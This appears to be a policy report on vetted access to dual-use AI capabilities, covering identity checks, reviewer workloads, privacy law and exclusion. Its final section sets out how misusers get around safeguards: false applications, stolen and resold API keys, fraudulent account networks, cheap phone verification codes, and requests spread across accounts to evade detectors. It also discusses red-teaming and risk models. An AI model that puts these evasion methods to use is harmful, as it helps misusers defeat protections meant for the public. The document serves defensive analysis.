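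An independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software cannot join Google's Fairwind programme, because he has no organisation for Google to check and no internal security team to limit access to. OpenAI would accept his passport, and he might get fewer refusals within days. The weakness of OpenAI's more open programme is that anyone else with a genuine passport and no record might get the same treatment.

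### The case for arming defenders first

All three companies defend these programmes with a similar argument. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the argument in detail before any of the programmes existed and calls the idea differential access. Attackers can't use a software flaw once it has been repaired and users have installed the repair. They will probably get similar AI capabilities eventually, from another company or a downloadable model, so the developer can do the most good by letting defenders search for flaws first.

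The paper describes three approaches, which become stricter as capabilities become more dangerous. A developer can promote access to low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones by checking users, and deny the riskiest to almost everyone by default. Even under the strictest approach, the paper recommends giving some defenders access so that they can prepare. It also advises developers to consider how mature a defender's organisation is, because a powerful tool is of little use without staff to act on its findings.

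Google's programme fits the middle approach, and Flynn makes the same argument for it. He writes that early access gives defenders "a vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before criminals can exploit new capabilities. He also claims that CodeMender can produce a verified repair in minutes, while people might take weeks.

There is some evidence that defenders benefit. According to The Indian Express, Google says Argon found a flaw, missed by other leading models, that exposed sensitive personal information in medical software used by hospitals worldwide. Google also says Carbon's first users quickly found previously unknown flaws, Engadget reports. Thales, a French defence and security company in the Fairwind Program, said its early evaluation of CodeMender showed "the potential to reduce vulnerability discovery time by over 95%", according to Help Net Security. *Google Widens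 Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app.

All of these reports come from Google or its partners, and an early evaluation uses the cautious word "potential". More importantly, they cover finding flaws, while the argument for a head start depends on repairing them and getting the repairs installed. Google has not published how many flaws Fairwind partners fixed before it opened Argon or Carbon to paying customers. That number would be the best single measure of whether the head start was worthwhile.

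Thirteen days is too short for most of the hospitals and power companies on Google's priority list to fix much, though it is enough for a few well-staffed technology companies. A software company that finds a flaw on the first day might repair it by the thirteenth, but a hospital then has to test the new version on its own equipment and find a time to install it, which can easily take longer.

The argument that vetted access gives defenders a head start is stronger if the permissive version is what matters. An attacker who buys Carbon through the API gets a model that should refuse to help him break into a system, while an approved defender can use a version of Argon with fewer refusals. That advantage lasts as long as the safeguards hold, which could be months. The argument therefore depends less on release dates than on the same classifiers and account checks that protect the wider release.

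### Small defenders wait

Google's order of priority leaves out most of the organisations that criminals attack. Town councils, dental practices and twenty-person firms are not critical infrastructure and have no penetration testing teams, so they will get the new cyber tools last, if at all.

Google argues in part that small organisations benefit indirectly, because most of them write no software and gain when a large platform repairs the products they use. This is true, and it is the best reason for putting technology platforms on the list. But attackers can also learn from every repair where the flaw was, and the criminals' exploit_agent system relied on this. If AI tools lead large companies to publish repairs much faster, the organisations slowest to install those repairs could be worse off for a while.

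Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models, according to Flynn, though these lack the cyber versions' permissions. Google's charitable arm has spent $36 million on 35 clinics that give free security support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. That is about $29,000 per organisation, which could pay for a good deal of basic security work.

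Security companies may close more of the gap than the laboratories do. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike extended Project QuiltWorks, its programme against flaws discovered with AI, to the contractors that run computer systems for small businesses. *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company aims to give small firms the same protection as large ones. This is a vendor's promise, but working through contractors makes sense because they can judge a list of software flaws and their clients cannot. To reach small defenders, a laboratory could vet a few hundred such contractors more easily than a few million of their clients.

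Google allows a Fairwind partner to give access only to its internal teams, and the partner may not share or resell it. This rule makes misuse easier to trace. If Google applies the rule strictly, a contractor can't give its clients direct use of the model, and it is unclear whether the contractor's own staff may use it on a client's systems.

### Who decides who is trusted

In all of these programmes the company writes the criteria, judges the applicants and can reverse its decisions. Google promises to "review and respond to eligible partners who meet our criteria", which does not commit it to answering anyone else. Its rules do not describe an appeal process. The US government's voluntary process gives officials early access to the models, but Google's announcements do not describe officials having any role in choosing partners.

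Google's commercial interest is hard to separate from its judgment of whom to trust. Applicants go through the sales side of Google Cloud, and membership gives a security company an advantage over rivals that Google has rejected or not yet reached. Google also sells security services, so it competes with some of the applicants it judges. Microsoft's face recognition rules raised the same problem because they favoured customers with an account team.

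OpenAI tried to answer this objection in April. It said that it did not want to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves, and that it would rely on clear criteria such as identity checks and automate them over time. Automatic rules are fairer because they treat a small rival and a large customer alike, but they do this by using less information about each applicant. Assessing whether an organisation will use a model well requires the kind of judgment that critics distrust.

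Outside oversight would let Google keep its discretion over whom to admit while making it accountable for those decisions. Google could publish how many organisations apply, how many it refuses and on what general grounds, and let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the refusals. It could also tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed, unless that would help an impostor. These measures would show whether Google turns away competitors and small organisations more often than its larger customers, without requiring it to admit anyone it distrusts.

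## Could users be vetted at consumer scale?

Shah and colleagues propose vetting people who seek dual-use capabilities, but they do not explain how a company could do this for a mass product. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 and more than one billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). The latest published figure, from Alphabet's third-quarter results in October, is still one billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* and Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026).

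A company could vet users at this scale in three ways. It could check everyone before they use the app. It could check only people who ask for a gated capability or whose requests set off a detector. Or it could approve institutions, such as universities and hospitals, and let them vouch for their members. Google's Fairwind Program already relies on institutions, but only about 650 of them.

### How many reviewers would it take?

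Suppose each review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year. If the company checks only people who ask, suppose 1% of users apply. If it relies on institutions, suppose each one vouches for 500 people and takes ten hours to vet. These figures are illustrative, except for the number of users.

| Design | Reviews | Hours of work | Full-time reviewers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 1 billion people | 250 million | 125,000 |
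| Check on request | 10 million people | 2.5 million | 1,250 |
| Institutions vouch | 20,000 institutions | 200,000 | 100 |

An application rate of 1% is probably too high. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide. Ten million applicants could include all of them plus several million biologists, students and hobbyists.

Reviewing every user would take a workforce about two-thirds the size of Alphabet's, which was around 190,000 people in 2025. A company could avoid most of this work by using software to check identities and not asking users about their purposes. At Wybitul's estimate of under $2 per identity check, checking a billion users would cost up to $2 billion. Alphabet could afford that, since its net profit was about $26 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Infobae. Users would also spend about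 83 million hours on the checks if each took five minutes.

The stronger objection is that almost none of these checks would be useful. A company that checked everyone would collect a billion identity documents, mostly from people who use the app for recipes and homework. With a capability gate, it could check only the people who ask for something risky.

Checking people on request is much cheaper, even with human reviewers. At an assumed $60,000 each, 1,250 reviewers would cost $75 million a year. But if most of the ten million people applied when the programme opened, those reviewers would take a year to reach the last of them. Checking them all within a month would take about 15,000 reviewers, most of whom the company would not need afterwards.

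The workload also depends on what prompts a check. If one flag were enough, far more than 1% of users would be checked, since even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many frequent users at least once a year. It would be better to let users decide whether to be checked. Someone whose question about viruses was refused could apply for access or drop the subject, and most people would probably drop it.

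### What software can settle

Software can compare a passport photograph with a selfie, search sanctions lists, and match a company's name and address with official records. If it settled 90% of the ten million applications, 125 reviewers could handle the rest in a year at 15 minutes each. But those would be the hard ones, and 15 minutes is not long to decide whether a hospital may test infusion pumps that run another company's software. If one in twenty of the ten million applications needed two hours, those alone would take 500 reviewers a year.

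Judging applicants' purposes is harder to automate. A language model could compare each applicant's statement with the use-case policy and reject the implausible ones. But applicants can also use a language model to write their statements, so a liar can produce a convincing one with almost no effort.

Human reviewers would have trouble too, because dangerous applicants would be so rare. Each of the 1,250 reviewers would read about 8,000 applications a year. If 1,000 of the ten million applicants intended serious harm, a reviewer would see fewer than one a year on average. A reviewer who approved everyone would be right 99.99% of the time, and people struggle to stay alert for something they almost never see. Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, so some airports insert images of fake weapons among the real bags. The invented applications that a laboratory might use to measure its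 reviewers' error rate could also keep them alert.

### Identity checks that companies already run

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already check identities in some of their products:

| Scheme | What people provide | Published coverage | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ads (advertisers) | Proof of identity | 98% of ads seen in Australia in 2025 | None, only a relative improvement in wrongful suspensions |
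| Android (app developers) | Government ID and $25 | Over 99% of app installs worldwide | None |
| OpenAI (API organisations and some other users) | Government ID, business documents, or both | None | None |
| Claude (some users) | Government photo ID, sometimes a selfie | None | None |

Advertiser verification is the most mature of the four. The Australian figure comes from Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Google also suspended 594,000 advertiser accounts in Australia that year. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* puts the worldwide total at more than 24.9 million, including 4 million for scam-related activity. These totals do not separate verified advertisers from unverified ones, so nobody outside Google can tell how many verified advertisers went on to break the rules.

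The check does make bans harder to escape. According to PPC Land, an advertiser suspended for a serious violation cannot get back in by opening a new account, because the verified identity links back to the suspension. Gemini users known only by an email address could get around a ban by using a new one, so preventing this is probably the greatest benefit Gemini could get from verification.

Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* also reports that wrongful suspensions fell by over 80% and that Google resolves 99% of appeals within 24 hours. But it doesn't give the number of wrongful suspensions before or after, so the remaining number could be a few hundred businesses or a few hundred thousand. StubGroup, which helps advertisers recover suspended accounts, still hears from "a steady stream" of legitimate businesses, though it has an interest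 in making the problem look large, as Google does in making it look small.

Android's developer verification scheme grew quickly. Google opened it to all developers in March 2026 and began enforcing it on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, through seven app stores. According to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026), registering an app takes less than ten minutes, and developers have registered millions of apps. Google will start extending the rule to every country in January 2027. Developers pay $25 and provide a government identity document, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*.

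Google's coverage figures for ads and apps measure use rather than the number of people verified. A few popular apps account for a large share of installs, so thousands of small developers could be unverified without much effect on the 99% figure. Before enforcement began, Google (2026) claimed to cover nearly all installs from Google Play but only "a large majority" of installs from elsewhere. If a laboratory reported the share of its traffic that came from verified users, that figure would likewise not show how many occasional users were unverified.

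OpenAI introduced its checks in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's later rules, in *API Organization Verification*, allow a person to verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. For some products OpenAI also checks the business, and may compare its details with tax or registration records and ask how it intends to use them.

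Applicants who fail OpenAI's verification keep the access they already had, and some can retry or appeal, but OpenAI does not manually override results or explain individual decisions. Developers have complained that verification sessions expired and would not restart, leaving them with credits they could not spend on the models they wanted. These are individual reports, and OpenAI does not publish a failure rate to compare them with.

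Anthropic checks the identity of some Claude users when they try to use certain capabilities, and of others during what it calls routine integrity checks. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, verification typically takes under five minutes, users get several attempts, and those who still fail can ask staff to review their case. This design is the closest to checking people on request, and it is gentler than OpenAI's because someone with a worn passport or a poor camera can reach a person.

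### Identity is not intent

None of these four schemes establishes what a customer intends to do. IlSoftware.it's *Android e sideloading* (2026) explains that Android's check confirms who distributes an app and that the app belongs to them, but does not certify that the app is safe. OpenAI tells customers that verification is only "one part of access eligibility". Anthropic warns that it may still ban an account after verification.

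Google can make up for this with advertisers and app developers because it can inspect what they produce. It reviews ads before showing them, and blocked over 99% of the violating ads it caught in 2025 before anyone saw them. An AI company can monitor only a user's requests, not what the user does with the answers, which is why Shah and colleagues want monitoring to continue after approval.

Another difference is that Android allows exceptions to registration. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing an ID. Experienced users can install unregistered apps after accepting a warning and, according to UA.News, waiting 24 hours. These exceptions are reasonable because the person who accepts the risk is the one whose phone might get infected. An AI company cannot make the same exception for help with biological weapons, because other people would suffer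 the harm.

A company might still be able to allow limited use of less dangerous capabilities without ID. It could let unverified users ask a few dual-use security questions a month, enough for a student's coursework. But the limit would do little if people could open new accounts freely, so the company would need some way to tell when two accounts belonged to the same person. A verified phone number would reveal less about the user than a passport, but it would be weaker evidence of identity.

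### Letting institutions vouch for their members

Institutions know things that an AI company would struggle to find out, such as whether someone still works in a university's virology department and whether a committee has approved her project. If the university vouched for her, as Fairwind partners do for their staff, the company would not need to see her passport.

Academic access programmes give some idea of how well this might work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes through which researchers can get free or subsidised access to advanced AI, including six run by OpenAI and Anthropic, and coded each programme's public terms in two separate AI-assisted passes. The programmes mostly offer seats and credits, so they provide little evidence about how to screen for danger, but they depend on the same cooperation between an AI provider and a university.

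| Question about the ten programmes | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the terms state who is eligible? | Yes in 9 |
| Do they accept only certain types of institution? | Yes in 5 |
| Do they state how long access lasts? | No in 6 |
| Do they make clear who is liable for use and for added members? | No in 5 to 7 |
| Do they report how people used the access, or what came of it? | No in 7 |
| Do they establish that a researcher can start the intended work without further action by the institution? | No in 8 or 9 |

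The ranges reflect disagreement between the two passes, which was considerable on the last question. Lavinda also counts unclear terms as a "no" on that question, so the result does not show that eight or nine programmes obstruct researchers.

Uncertainty about liability is the most serious problem for a company that wants institutions to vouch for people. In one of Anthropic's programmes, the head of a research group can add other lab members once Anthropic has verified the group. If a student she adds misuses the model, it should already be clear whether she, the university or Anthropic was responsible for checking him. A university that might be blamed would either check its members carefully or refuse to vouch for anyone.

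Lavinda also writes that she received a workspace with 25 seats for her own group, but her university required staff to have even free AI tools reviewed. She asked for permission, explained that the group would use only public or unrestricted information, and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had given her a decision or told her who would make one. This is a single case, described by the person who was waiting, but a similar delay is plausible at any university that has a policy and nobody assigned to make decisions under it.

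The earlier figure of 100 reviewers therefore leaves out most of the work. If 20,000 institutions each spent 15 minutes on each of 500 members, they would spend 2.5 million hours in total, the same as the company would spend reviewing applicants individually. The institutions might make better decisions because they know the people, but large universities with compliance offices would handle the work far more easily than small colleges.

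### Who would be left out

If users needed an institution to vouch for them, those with no institution to do so would be shut out, including independent researchers who look for flaws in free software, retired scientists, and students whose universities never answer. Half of the programmes Lavinda studied accept applicants only from certain types of institution. A company that relies on institutions would also need a route for individuals, and would have to pay reviewers to run it.

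Checks on individuals exclude different people. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Most live in poorer countries and many do not use chatbots, but the schemes also exclude some people who have identification. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents and digital IDs. An applicant whose passport is away for renewal could wait weeks for a capability that others can get in five minutes. If 1% of ten million applicants lacked an acceptable document, 100,000 people would be excluded.

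Nationality matters too. OpenAI accepts documents only from the countries and territories it supports, though these can include residence permits, which may help some people who have moved abroad. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but bans accounts created in places where it does not offer its service. These rules can serve export controls or security, but they also shut out honest researchers in the excluded countries, whatever they work on.

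Fees and registration are a further burden. Keep Android Open, a campaign against Google's developer verification, objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms, provide identification and list all their current and future apps. It also argues that people bought Android devices on the promise of an open platform. That argument applies less to Gemini, which has never been open in that sense. The objection to registering centrally with one company still applies, especially if several leading AI companies adopt similar rules.

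Vetting also carries a privacy risk. When Anthropic introduced ID checks, TechRadar reported that some users worried the company would store their data. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic's staff can look at the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but do not copy the images to the company's systems. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and limits how long Persona keeps it, though the limit is not in its public guidance.

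Using a contractor keeps identity documents separate from chat records, which reduces the damage from a single breach but does not prevent one. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have seen the government IDs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A store of ten million passports would be a much more attractive target. The safest design would delete the document as soon as the check succeeds and keep only the result, but the company would then have less evidence if it later needed to identify someone who misused the service or settle an appeal.

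Verifying every user's identity would also tie chat records to real names. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and politics, and a court can order a company to hand over those records. A journalist or dissident might accept an identity check for access to a dangerous capability but not for ordinary use of the app. This is another reason to check people only when they request such access.

### A tiered scheme under outside control

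Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose to set the amount of checking by how capable an AI system is:

| Tier | Intended users | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers, the public | None needed; people may use it anonymously |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Registration, identity checks and usage records, stricter for more capable systems |
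| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | Full identification and logging; the provider can withdraw access |

They would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its declared purpose and safety record. The strictest result would decide the tier, so a company could not move a powerful model into the learning tier by selling it to schools.

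Toh and Jain's scheme keeps access to low-risk systems anonymous and spares most people any check. It is much harder to apply to a product like Gemini, which gives ordinary subscribers a frontier model. Because the scheme assigns a whole system to one tier, Gemini 4 Argon would probably belong in the top tier, open only to vetted organisations. Millions of subscribers would then lose a model they use for harmless work because it could be dangerous in a few fields. A capability gate avoids this if its detectors or unlearning work well. Otherwise, Toh and Jain's stricter rule would be the better choice.

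Toh and Jain also want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide which system belongs in which tier. This would answer some of the complaints about companies setting their own criteria, but it would not reduce the number of applicants, and someone would still have to judge each one.

### What European rules require and limit

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google has signed it. The code calls on developers of the most capable models to adopt safety measures appropriate to the risks, and gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example. It does not require a company to check the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot. Google could therefore argue that a small vetted programme, combined with filters and monitoring for everyone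 else, is enough.

Data protection law limits how much vetting a company could do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and must not keep it longer than necessary. It would be hard to argue that Google needs to collect passports from a billion users when it could check only the people who ask for a risky capability. Google also could not freely reuse the documents it already holds from advertisers and Android developers, because it collected them for other purposes.

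Matching a selfie to a passport falls under stricter rules because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. A company would usually need the applicant's explicit consent, which counts only if the applicant has a real choice. Anyone who refused the face scan would therefore need another way to qualify, such as a video call with a reviewer or a letter from an employer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules, including the one on biometric checks.

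The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can generally demand that a human review them. Losing access to one chatbot feature might not be serious enough, but it could be for a security researcher who earns a living with it. OpenAI's refusal to override results by hand might then be hard to defend. Human review would not cost much. If software refused 5% of ten million applicants and half of them asked for a 15-minute review, about 31 full-time reviewers could handle the requests in a year.

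Another European law could make the checks less intrusive. It requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People can use this app to prove a single fact about themselves, such as a professional qualification, without handing over a copy of their passport. An AI lab could use the wallet to confirm that a biologist is qualified and store nothing else. However, OpenAI and Anthropic currently do not accept digital IDs.

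## How easily could a determined misuser get around it?

Someone a lab would deny access can still try to reach a restricted capability in four ways. They can lie about their identity or purpose to pass the checks, use someone else's access, skip vetting and spread their requests over time or across many accounts, or use another company's model.

### Testing the defences

Shah and colleagues propose red teaming to find weaknesses in the safeguards (Section 5.8). The testers identify the assumptions that the safety case depends on. One might be that the classifiers detect any user who asks about a particular step in making a biological weapon. The testers then search for questions about that step that the classifiers miss. If they find some, the developer has to decide whether the rest of the safety case still holds or whether the safeguard needs more work.

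Testers can write attacks by hand, generate them in bulk with an AI model, search automatically for inputs that work, or target one safeguard, such as unlearning. To make up for a real attacker's greater effort, a developer could also loosen the thresholds at which the safeguards act during testing.

Google DeepMind lists three places for a team testing the safeguards to attack: the API for ordinary requests, the API for fine-tuning, and ways around the API, such as stealing the model's weights. A team that kept to this list would never file a false application or borrow an approved employee's login, although the same procedure could be used to test both. The team would then be testing the assumption that everyone who uses an approved account is someone the laboratory meant to approve.

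Shah and colleagues also concede that developers lack a good way to turn the results of such tests into a number they could use to decide whether to release a model. People in the field still disagree about what red teaming is for, who should do it and how bad a finding has to be before it matters.

### Passing the checks under false pretences

The best evidence that people lie to get into special programmes comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which describes networks of fraudulent accounts that had used Claude at scale. According to Anthropic, the people setting up such accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and startups. Abuse of the security research arrangements is the most worrying, because laboratories also loosen safeguards for security researchers.

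Anthropic does not say how many accounts came through each programme, or whether any of them gained access to a restricted capability. The customers behind the networks wanted large numbers of ordinary answers. So the report shows that false applicants got past some of Anthropic's checks, but it does not show that they could have passed a review for help with dangerous biology.

People can also buy an account that has already passed an identity check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's study of account sellers, found one shop offering Google advertising accounts with a high trust rating for £5 to €300. Another sold TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name registration. An identity check ties an account to a person but cannot stop that person from selling it. An account approved for virology would be harder to buy than an advertising account, because few people have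 one and investigators would start with the seller.

A developer can tighten the checks, as Anthropic says it has done for all three programmes, and limit how often one person may try. If reviewers caught 95% of dishonest applications and judged each one independently, someone who applied under five identities would have a 23% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). OpenAI's rule that one person may verify only one account or organisation makes this harder, because each further attempt needs another person's documents.

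Monitoring after approval limits what someone can gain by lying to get approved. A man who falsely claims to design vaccines can ask about immunity without attracting attention, but he would struggle to explain why he asked how to get a live pathogen without a licence. If the laboratory also withholds the most dangerous material from ordinary scientists, as Marshall and colleagues propose, his approval will not give him access to it.

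What remains is the applicant with a genuine post and a hidden intention, whom better document checks would not find.

### Using somebody else's access

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, which partly explains how they gained access, and the group was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story, according to Fortune (2026). The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

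Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, so some details may be wrong. If the account is broadly right, nobody had to deceive a reviewer. Anthropic had chosen the 50 organisations carefully, but staff at companies not on the list could also reach the model.

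A larger programme has more places where this can happen. Suppose each member organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in:

| Member organisations | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Leaks expected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 650 | 99.9% | 6.5 |

The 1% is only an illustration, and Google gives its restricted cyber models to only some of its 650 Fairwind partners. But a company that expands a programme more than tenfold has to reduce the risk at each partner by the same factor to keep the overall risk the same.

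A misuser can also rent stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some groups break into companies and other services pool the stolen access and rent it out. One such service sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly a million dollars.

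Some attackers have also automated the theft. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

A misuser with stolen access never reveals his own identity to the developer. The developer's records show the victim's name, any ban applies to the victim, and the account's history mixes his requests with those of a legitimate business. However, he has to trust criminals who may be able to read his requests. He also gets only what the victim was allowed to use, and very few companies are approved for a restricted capability. With an ordinary company's key, he still faces the same refusals and classifiers as everyone else.

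Developers have good defenses against theft on this scale. They can cap spending, raise an alarm when use jumps, and cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft. The resale service announced several outages, and Google's researchers think these happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. For restricted models, a developer can require each user to log in individually with a physical security key, as Google does in Fairwind, so that a copied password or API key is not enough to get in.

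These measures work less well against someone who makes few requests. Two hundred requests are 0.04% of the 500,000 that the thief made in one working day, and they would not noticeably increase a busy company's use. An employee on an approved team already has access and does not need to steal anything.

### Spreading requests over many accounts

A misuser without approval can stay on the public product, keep each request mild, and move to a new account when he loses the old one. The best-documented case is the one Anthropic described in February 2026, although the goal there was to copy a model, not to hurt anyone. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Between them, it said, they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

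| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted to copy | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

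Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access through large pools of accounts. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

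Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the report to argue for American export controls, so its description of their motives calls for some caution. But it is well placed to count accounts on its own service. Based on its totals, the average fraudulent account lasted long enough for about 670 exchanges.

New accounts are cheap. Many online platforms ask a new user to type in a code sent by text message, and a market has grown up to supply the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* tracks its daily prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, and University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

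| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the study, called such costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). When the researchers used the codes to try to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Even at the lower rate, a working American account would cost about $1.24. The averages cover social media, shopping and other platforms, and the price for a particular chatbot could be higher.

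Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. A government can therefore raise the price of fake accounts by regulating SIM cards, but a misuser can buy a number from a cheaper country unless the AI company treats such numbers as suspicious. A company that did so would wrongly suspect many honest users who live in those countries.

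Anthropic caught the copying because of its volume. Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic says it has since built classifiers and tools that recognise coordinated accounts, and that it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Someone who wants help with one attack leaves no such pattern. They might send a few hundred requests from five accounts over three months, probably too few to stand out in a consumer product's traffic even if a detector compares accounts.

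### How much delay does a ban add?

A ban costs a misuser time, and a simple model gives an idea of how much:

delay = requests needed × chance that each request leads to a ban × days needed to regain access

Suppose a misuser's project needs 200 answers and each request has a 10% chance of ending in a ban. He should expect 20 bans. These delay him by 20 days in total if he needs a day to return after each one, and by 600 days if he needs 30.

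| Requests needed | Chance of a ban per request | Days to regain access | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 1 | 20 days |
| 200 | 10% | 30 | 600 days |
| 200 | 1% | 30 | 60 days |
| 20 | 10% | 30 | 60 days |

A better detector raises the chance of a ban, but if the developer catches more misusers by lowering the detection threshold, it also wrongly bans more honest people. Making it take longer to regain access doesn't cause more wrongful bans, since it affects only people who have already lost an account, including those banned by mistake. Identity checks are the obvious way to do this, because a misuser whose account was tied to a passport needs another person's passport to return.

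Parallel accounts undermine the model more than anything else, because the formula applies only to a misuser who has one account and waits idly after each ban. If he prepares 20 replacements at once, the 600-day delay shrinks to about 30 days, and if he has them ready before he starts, it almost disappears. Twenty verification codes would cost him about $5 at the average American price. Twenty bans would have removed only 0.1% of the 20,000-account network that Anthropic found.

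Other assumptions matter too, and they do not all help the misuser:

- The chance of a ban stays the same. A misuser may learn which requests are safe, and then the chance falls. A developer that links his new account to the old one can start from suspicion, and then it rises.
- He needs 200 answers. A more capable model may do in one long task what used to take dozens of questions, so the delay could shrink from one model generation to the next even if the detectors stay equally good.
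- He does nothing while he waits. In practice he can work on other parts of the project or ask a different company's model.
- A ban costs only time. If the developer also reported him to the police after some bans, he could lose much more than an account.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a way to get from red-teaming results to a release decision, a step that Shah and colleagues left open. They imagine a developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm, and show how the developer might argue that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold. Clymer works at Redwood Research, and several co-authors work at Britain's AI Security Institute.

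Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent all the steps needed to cause the harm. Paid red-teamers try to get each request answered despite the safeguards, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent trying. The curve measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards.

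Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells a tester when he would have been banned and adds a penalty to his time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team cannot try. This gives a tested figure for the "days to regain access" in the simple model.

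The developer then asks how many people would pay that price. In the model that Clymer and colleagues use,

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance that an attempt succeeds

The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with its safeguarded model on the market and the risk without it, and the difference is the risk the model adds. Experts have to supply most of the inputs, including the number of attempts and how long people will persist.

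The delay figures show how this works. Suppose the misuser can use 10 answers a day, so that 200 answers take 20 days without any bans. Suppose also that people give up at a steady rate and last 90 days on average, and that anyone who collects all 200 answers succeeds:

| Safeguards | Days needed | Share of people who last that long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80% |
| Bans, with one day to return | 40 | 64% |
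| Bans, with 30 days to return | 620 | 0.1% |

In this example, bans that a misuser can undo in a day would prevent only a fifth of the successes, while bans that hold for a month would prevent nearly all of them. The exact shares depend on the invented figure of 90 days. Someone willing to spend three years on his plan would outlast even the month-long bans, and the one-day bans would barely delay him.

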